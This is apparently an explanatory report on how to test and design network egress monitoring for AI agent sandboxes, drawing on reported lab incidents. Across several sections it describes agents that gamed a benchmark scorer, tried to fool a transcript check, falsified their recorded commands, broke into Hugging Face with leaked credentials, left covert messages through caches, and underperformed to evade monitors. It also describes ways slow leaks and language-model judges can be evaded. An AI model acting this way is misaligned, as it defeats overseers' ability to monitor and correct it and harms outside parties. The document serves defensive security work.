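| Time to stop | From the same first byte until no more data can leave | Harm from data that has already gone |
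| False alarms per day | Alerts about harmless traffic, divided by the days observed | Missed leaks |

Studies define time to detection differently. *Synthetic APTs* measures it from the attacker's first observable action to the defender's first detection event, which can be an alert, a log entry or a response. For egress telemetry, a log entry is too weak a sign of detection, because almost every transfer creates one whether or not anyone suspects it.

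An attempt that never triggers an alert has no time to alert, and leaving such attempts out of the average makes poor telemetry look fast. The operator should report these attempts as misses and give the median and slowest times for the rest.

Detecting an attacker quickly doesn't guarantee stopping it quickly. In one of the simulated company networks that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used, a small defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than a leading model did. But the small model failed to change stolen credentials, and it locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

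The time to stop also depends on when counting starts. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, so the time to stop was roughly three days counted from the first such action.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its reasoning monitors flag concerning activity. If the people on call can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Both periods begin after detection, so they exclude the time it takes to detect the activity, which is the hardest part to measure. At 1 MB per second, an agent could send out 3.6 GB in that hour alone.

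False alarms belong in the same table because an operator can make the other three measures look better just by lowering the threshold.

### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose the telemetry misses a share m of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest miss rate still compatible with no misses is the one for which

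(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

When m is small, (1 − m)ⁿ is close to e^(−mn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

m ≈ 3 ÷ n

An operator that catches all 60 attempts can therefore still have a miss rate as high as about 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a miss, and a single miss in 60 raises it to about 8%. Likewise, 30 days without a false alarm is compatible with an average of one every ten days.

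The formula can be far too optimistic for adaptive attempts, because they aren't independent. The adversary may learn from 59 failures how to succeed on the 60th. In AISI's July exercise, one agent left instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. Defenders learn too, so later attempts can become easier to catch. Copies of one model may also keep coming up with the same plan. If 60 runs contain only six different plans, they are closer to six trials, and the limit is about 39%.

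A better unit is a whole campaign, in which a fresh adversary makes as many attempts as a fixed budget allows. The campaign counts as a miss if any attempt succeeds. Testers should reset the environment between campaigns and vary the models, instructions and human experts. Sixty such campaigns would support the 5% limit for adversaries like those tested. The main expense may be engineers' time rather than computation. AISI spent less than £1,000 on model use in its two-week exercise, but sorting real problems from noise took up its most experienced engineers' time.

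Even then, the limit applies only to that kind of adversary in that environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### When the model holds back

A model that refuses to attack, or attacks with less than its full ability, makes the telemetry look better than it is. Refusals are easier to correct for. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, Fable 5 answered 56% of a matched set of prompts and Fable 5.1 answered 76%. Among answered prompts, the adaptive search succeeded 9.7% and 12.1% of the time, respectively. Much of the newer model's apparent weakness therefore came from refusing less often. In a telemetry test, a run in which the model refuses should count as no attempt rather than as a successful detection.

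Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could underperform undetected and sometimes evade internal monitors. AISI has tested ten methods for detecting such underperformance. A simpler check for a telemetry test is to switch the detectors off, tell the model so, and ask it to send the same dummy data. If it still fails, its failures with the detectors on are only weak evidence that the detectors work. Comparing the model with human experts and other developers' models also helps, because a model that misses a route the others find easily may be holding back or may lack the skill. Either way, its result shouldn't count as evidence that the telemetry works.

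### When the model recognises the test

A model that thinks its environment is simulated may not try to hide, or it may behave better than it would in a real one. Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents in simulation. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in one scenario, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

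A model's statement that it is in a test isn't reliable evidence of what drives its actions, either. During the real incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation despite considerable evidence to the contrary. AISI also reports mixed evidence on whether the agents in its July exercise understood that their actions were real.

Anthropic investigated this partly by restarting a model from a chosen point in the transcript with altered evidence about whether the setting was real. Stronger evidence that it was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An operator can do the same in a telemetry test by changing one cue at a time, such as the age of the files or the names of the services, and comparing the traffic. If the adversary hides more carefully when the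 setting looks real, the operator should rely on the results from the most realistic version.

### When the motive comes from an instruction

Telling a model to attack also gives it permission, which can affect its behavior more than whether it thinks the target is real. Anthropic replayed the moment when Claude Opus 4.7 had found a real company's website, and the model acted against the site in about 69% of runs. Adding a record that showed a long-established business barely changed the rate, to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a more forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero.

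A test that tells a model to leak data measures what the model can do with permission, not how often it would leak data for its own reasons or whether it would hide the leak in the same way. OpenAI gives a similar caveat about its Astra findings, which come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

One remedy is to give the agent an ordinary task that it can't complete within the rules, without mentioning attacking or hiding. Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't indicated that misbehaviour could be as severe as it was in the incidents. The company had never run a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added one to its routine tests. To test egress telemetry, the operator could put a file the task needs on a stand-in for a forbidden service, which releases the file only in exchange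 for the dummy data. Many agents will give up or ask for help, so these runs are mainly useful for measuring how often leaks occur and seeing what they look like. The operator still needs agents instructed to act as adversaries to get enough attempts to test the detectors.

Outside investigators can help by reproducing real incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants these investigators to be able to run the models involved in similar situations and search the training data for earlier examples. An operator could test its detectors on traffic from those reproductions, in which the agents would have a motive of their own.

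### Published tests and OpenAI's plans

AISI's cloud exercise comes closest to the test described here. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced system flagged some of its aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. But the exercise was mainly a search for configuration errors, and AISI doesn't report how much data could have left before an alert or how many false alarms the systems normally raise. AISI says its Control Red Team also tests the internal monitors of leading AI companies.

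Anthropic tested its safeguards against its own past incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of the three main incidents. OpenAI similarly estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the July agents earlier. These replays are useful checks for known failures, but the models in those incidents had no chance to adapt to the new safeguards.

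OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to regularly test the security of its research environments, including their software, supporting services and configuration. Initial assessments go through its existing security and red-team processes, and the company is working towards continuous red-teaming by more autonomous agents. It is also adding tripwires, and automated probers that regularly check whether controls work as intended.

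A prober can reveal that a firewall rule has stopped working, but only an agent that adapts can test whether the rule was good enough to begin with. Running such agents continuously makes sense because each new model changes both the likely adversary and the normal traffic. OpenAI's plan doesn't specify what the red-team agents will know about the detectors, or whether the people who respond to alerts will know when a test is under way. With constant testing, responders may assume that every alert is a test, so the company would need a quick way to confirm which ones are real.

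## Deciding what telemetry may be relied on for and what must be prevented

A test shows how often and how quickly an operator's telemetry catches a leak. Whether the result is good enough depends on what the operator uses the telemetry for, because an adversarial agent undermines some uses far more than others.

| Use | What it requires | Against an adversarial agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a leak in time to stop it | An alert and a response that together take less time than the leak | Can work for large payloads behind a bandwidth cap, but not for a key |
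| Slowing an agent that fears detection | An agent that knows of the monitoring and wants to avoid it | Works until the agent learns what the monitoring misses |
| Reconstructing events | Complete records in a place the agent can't change | Works if the agent never controls the systems that write or store them |
| Showing that nothing left | Records of every exit in which any leak would stand out | Fails, though the records can support an upper limit |

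An operator can stop a leak partway only if

payload ÷ permitted rate > time to alert + time to stop

Suppose a flow log reveals a transfer after 20 minutes and staff need another hour to stop it. To keep 144 GB of compressed weights from leaving in those 80 minutes, outbound traffic has to be capped below 30 MB per second. For 100 MB of source code the limit is about 21 kB per second, and for a 32-byte key it is one byte every two and a half minutes. No useful connection is that slow, so an alert comes too late to keep a key from leaving.

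The July incident suggests that deterrence can push an agent towards something worse. Within about four hours, according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had found a general way to generate the answers that ExploitGym's scorer expected. They held off using it for days because they feared a transcript check, which OpenAI never ran. They spent those days trying to fool the check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. Deterrence also requires the agent to know about the monitoring, which lets an adversarial agent study it.

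Telemetry is more reliable for reconstructing a leak afterward than for detecting it as it happens. An agent that stays below every alert threshold still leaves flow records, which become useful once someone finds the stolen data or sees a stolen key in use. The operator has to keep these records for longer than the leak and its discovery are likely to take.

The claim that no data left the sandbox is the hardest to support. A cumulative test with a narrow baseline can still miss about 96 MB in a year, so even if the baseline was right, the operator could say only that no more than about 100 MB left by that route in that year. To say that no data left at all, the operator would have to show that the sandbox had no exit or held nothing worth taking.

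### Keeping lasting secrets out of the sandbox

Some measures protect data even if nobody recognises a bad transfer. NVIDIA's red team recommends never giving an agent access to long-lived secrets. A secrets manager, a separate service that stores them, should release each secret only to the process that needs it. Many operators instead pass secrets through environment variables, which are settings a program can read while it runs. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when a container runs only the operator's own code, but not when an agent can run commands there.

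A proxy outside the sandbox can also add the credential to each request, so the agent can use the service without being able to copy the credential. The agent can still misuse the service while it runs, for instance by reading every file the credential gives access to, so the operator also has to keep the credential's permissions narrow.

### How long a credential should last

If a task does require a credential inside the sandbox, NVIDIA recommends a short-lived one with narrow permissions, which the operator revokes as soon as the task ends. The right lifetime depends on how fast the agent could leak the credential. If the credential has K unpredictable bits and the agent can send r bits an hour without anyone noticing, the leak takes K ÷ r hours. The table applies this formula to a 256-bit key and assumes that the leak starts as soon as the agent receives it.

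| Unnoticed leak rate | Time to send the key | Life left, one-hour credential | Life left, 24-hour credential | Life left, one-year credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits per hour | 26 hours | None | None | 364 days |
| 100 bits per hour | 2.6 hours | None | 21 hours | Almost a year |
| 1,000 bits per hour | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | Almost 24 hours | Almost a year |
| Whole key in one request | Under a second | One hour | 24 hours | One year |

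A one-hour credential with a 256-bit secret expires before the agent can leak all of it only if the agent can send fewer than 256 bits an hour. The operator should leave a margin, because a receiver who can test guesses quickly can work out the last 30 bits or so, which have only about a billion possible values. A sandbox with a pre-filled mirror and one reviewed output route might be that restrictive, but a sandbox that can send free-form requests to an outside service isn't. In that case, a short lifetime only limits how long a thief can use the credential, and an automated thief may need just a few seconds.

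Expiry also achieves little if the agent can get new credentials. OpenAI reports that on July 9 its package proxy issued agents access tokens that were valid for a year, although their later attempts to gain administrator rights failed. With the proxy's signing key, agents could create administrator credentials whenever they needed them. An operator can keep a signing key in separate hardware that signs requests without revealing the key. An agent in control of the proxy could still get signatures from the hardware, but only until the operator cut the connection.

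### Removing write access and reviewing outputs

In May, some of OpenAI's training runs had access to a web cache, a service that let agents read internet content under central controls. Agents used it to send write requests to Hugging Face with credentials they had found exposed online. They created a repository and then set up a relay to other sites. Limiting the cache to read requests would have blocked those write requests.

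However, agents can also leave messages for each other through read requests. In July, some agents requested web pages with made-up names through the package proxy, which kept the names in a cache that other agents could see. The operator can prevent this by giving each run its own cache or a read-only mirror.

A person can also check each output before it leaves. This is practical for a few reports a day but not for a large fleet, since 10,000 outputs at five minutes each would take more than 830 hours. A reviewer is unlikely to spot a key that an agent has hidden in ordinary-looking code, so the operator should restrict the form of the output too. If the agent may return only "pass" or "fail", each result carries at most one bit, and a 256-bit key would need 256 results. A score from 0 to 999 carries almost 10 bits, so 26 scores could be enough. These formats suit evaluations, but an agent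 whose job is to write code can't use them.

Prevention fails if the operator overlooks an outbound channel. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes a flaw that the security company Check Point found in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. The sandbox blocked outbound web traffic but allowed DNS queries, which could carry users' data out. OpenAI fixed the flaw on February 20, 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

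### Logs that the agent can't alter

An operator can make later changes to a log visible by linking its entries in a hash chain. Each entry gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

fingerprint n = H(entry n, fingerprint n − 1)

The hash function H turns its input into a short code, or fingerprint, that nobody can feasibly reproduce from a different input. Each log entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous one, so if someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. An agent that controls the log could recalculate the whole chain, so the operator has to keep copying the latest fingerprint to a system the agent can't reach. If the logging program also numbers its entries and sends one every minute even when nothing happens, a gap shows that records are missing.

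Wijk and colleagues found that most of the July transcripts were missing a small amount of the agent's activity, partly because container resets had wiped recent entries. Some agents tried to cause such resets, apparently without success. Others falsified entries by replacing part of the system that carried out their commands. A hash chain wouldn't have caught these entries, because they were already false when the system wrote them. The component that records an agent's commands therefore has to run where the agent can't replace it, and the operator needs another source to check its records against.

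Egress telemetry can be that other source. If the transcript shows a command that needs no network but the flow log shows an upload at the same time, the discrepancy needs explaining.

### Independent sensors

The benefit of adding sensors depends on whether they fail separately. Suppose each of two sensors misses 10% of leaks. If their failures are independent, both miss only 1%. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the agent gains control of both at once, perhaps through a shared administrator account. The chance that both miss the leak is then

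0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%

A third sensor under the same account would reduce this only to about 5%, so separating the accounts would help much more. Even on separate systems, sensors that all measure traffic may all miss a leak that resembles normal traffic. An operator gains more by combining network records with sensors on the machine, identity system logs, or the agent's written reasoning.

### Planted credentials

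If an operator plants a different decoy credential in each sandbox, an alert that one has been used also shows which sandbox the credential came from. False alarms should be rare, although a security scanner might try a credential.

Planted credentials would probably catch an agent that tests whatever it finds, as an agent did in July with the exposed Hugging Face credentials. If a sandbox contains one real credential and nine planted ones, an agent that picks one at random has a 90% chance of triggering the alert.

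An adversarial agent could avoid planted credentials by waiting to see which credential its task uses and taking only that one. Copying a planted credential triggers no alert until someone uses it, and a leak of documents or weights may involve no credential at all. Planted credentials are therefore a good extra alarm, but the absence of an alert is weak evidence that no data has left.

### Signals from the agent's reasoning

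A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning could raise an alert before any data leaves, so it is one of the few kinds of detection that could prevent a key from being stolen. OpenAI's monitors also examine the agent's actions for signs of exfiltration, deception and attempts to get around safeguards.

The July transcripts lend some support to OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. The agents tried to falsify their recorded actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning.

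An adversarial agent might not be so open, and Astra's reasoning is already harder to monitor. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for its monitors. An agent may be able to mislead a monitor that is a language model. NVIDIA's red team found that attackers routinely got past models that judged an agent's inputs or outputs, often by making a harmful request look like ordinary work. An operator that buys its agents from another company may not be able to see their full reasoning.

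### Who can stop a run

An alert is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it and does so quickly. OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the June alert. After the July 19 alert, they took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs.

OpenAI's new targets allow 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 for them to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour who may end the experiment. There was more than a day's warning before the breach of Hugging Face, so a response within these targets would have been fast enough to prevent it, provided that staff decided differently than they did in June.

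If nobody answers the alert, the run should stop automatically. OpenAI was still building this when it published its report. Pausing one session usually causes little disruption, so the stop needn't wait for a person. Ten false alarms a day, each pausing one agent for half an hour, would lose five hours of agent time. Pausing a whole fleet of 1,000 agents each time would lose 5,000 hours, so the automatic stop should apply to the smallest group that the alert concerns. OpenAI is also building a tool that can halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task.

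An attack may continue after the agent is stopped. In July, agents installed a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds, and ending the agents' runs would not have removed it. Responders also need to revoke credentials and warn anyone else affected. OpenAI plans to specify who makes these decisions, including who may approve a restart. A sensible rule is that any on-call responder can stop a run alone, but restarting it requires approval from someone outside the team that wants the results.

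Investigators also need to prepare their tools. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards rejected the attack commands in the logs. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, an open model run on its own machines.

### OpenAI's changes to its research network

On July 20, OpenAI blocked all outbound network access from the kind of research workloads involved, and later removed the package proxy from that environment. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

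OpenAI's longer-term plan puts prevention ahead of detection. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, directly or through another system, except through a cached internet service for specific workflows. They must run in virtual machines, with separate layers of network controls around the sandbox and the cluster. The plan also aims to keep workloads from changing their own network boundaries. OpenAI then applies exfiltration and volume detection to approved connections.

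This order is sensible because detection works better when there is less legitimate traffic to search. But the May web cache was also a cached internet service, and agents used it to write to outside sites. So the new design depends on how strictly OpenAI limits what workloads can send through the exception.

### What official texts require

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats theft by a model as an insider threat. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, defines insider threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. Companies that sign must protect unreleased weights against these threats. The listed measures include sandboxes around models, limits on output rates, frequent attack tests, and intrusion detection with a team that responds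 to alerts. Companies may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

The Code sets no maximum output rate, response time or acceptable miss rate, so a company could install all the listed tools and still overlook a slow leak. Its security commitment covers the theft of models rather than customers' documents or research findings. It also exempts any model less capable than one people can already download.

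If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights by the model itself, the company must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline therefore never takes effect for a leak that nobody discovers. The company must keep the documentation for at least five years.

FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, reproduces the basic control for network boundaries from NIST's catalogue in its *System and Communications Protection*. Organisations must monitor and control traffic at the external boundary and at important internal ones, and connect to outside networks only through managed interfaces. The internal requirement would cover a package proxy like OpenAI's if the organisation counted it as an important boundary.

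NIST's *Prevent Exfiltration*, the control that the SL5 draft builds on, covers both accidental and deliberate leaks. Its suggested techniques include disconnecting external network interfaces except when explicitly needed. Each organisation decides how often to run the required exfiltration tests.

Neither control is specific to AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced plans to adapt the catalogue to AI, including systems with one or several agents. This work was still at an early stage in February 2026, when NIST was collecting comments on an outline for predictive AI.

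The laboratories are also changing their frameworks. Anthropic now counts its own models among the risks to its systems, and OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned models to its incident response plan. Attempts to get around a boundary would trigger an escalation, as would unauthorised coordination between runs. The laboratories write these frameworks themselves and can change them.

### What isolation costs

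Stricter isolation makes agents less useful. OpenAI had given some workloads browsing or package access because they needed it. When OpenAI shut down ExploitGym after the incident, it also lost a test of its models' hacking ability that it had used to design safeguards.

Isolation can give an agent a reason to break out. The message board began in May when an agent couldn't get a protein database file it needed for its task and left a note asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings especially often when the tools or internet access they expected didn't work. An operator who tightens a sandbox should therefore supply the files agents need in advance, remove tasks that have become impossible, and let agents report that they are stuck without penalty.

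### The case for accepting some risk

Every organisation already gives its employees access to data that they could leak, because they couldn't work without it. The same reasoning can apply to agents. Isolation is worth its cost if

reduction in the chance of a leak × damage from the leak > cost of isolation

Suppose isolation would cost $2 million a year in lost work and would cut the annual chance of a serious leak from 2% to 0.5%. Isolation then pays for itself only if a leak would do more than about $133 million in damage. Leaking a leading model's weights could do that much damage, but leaking a test repository credential that expires in an hour could not.

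Agents in ordinary use may also be less likely to misbehave than those in the July tests. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the instructions and software of its coding product. But a company that ran 100 times as many sessions could still see a similar number of incidents.

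The choice can differ from one kind of data to another.

| What the agent can reach | What to prevent | What telemetry can add |
|---|---|---|
| Public code, with short-lived credentials | Access to anything else | Everyday alerts about careless agents |
| Private source code | Writing to accounts outside the organisation | Alerts on large transfers and a record for investigators |
| Signing keys | Any copy of the key in the sandbox | Alerts when someone uses a real or planted key unexpectedly |
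| Model weights | Any exit without a bandwidth cap | Time to stop a transfer that the cap has slowed |

The calculation is weakest on the chance of a leak, which an operator can't estimate from its own alerts. The damage may also fall on someone else. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its agents, yet it had to deal with a break-in to its production systems. An operator can reasonably accept a risk to its own code to get a more useful agent, but it has a much weaker case when other people would bear the loss.
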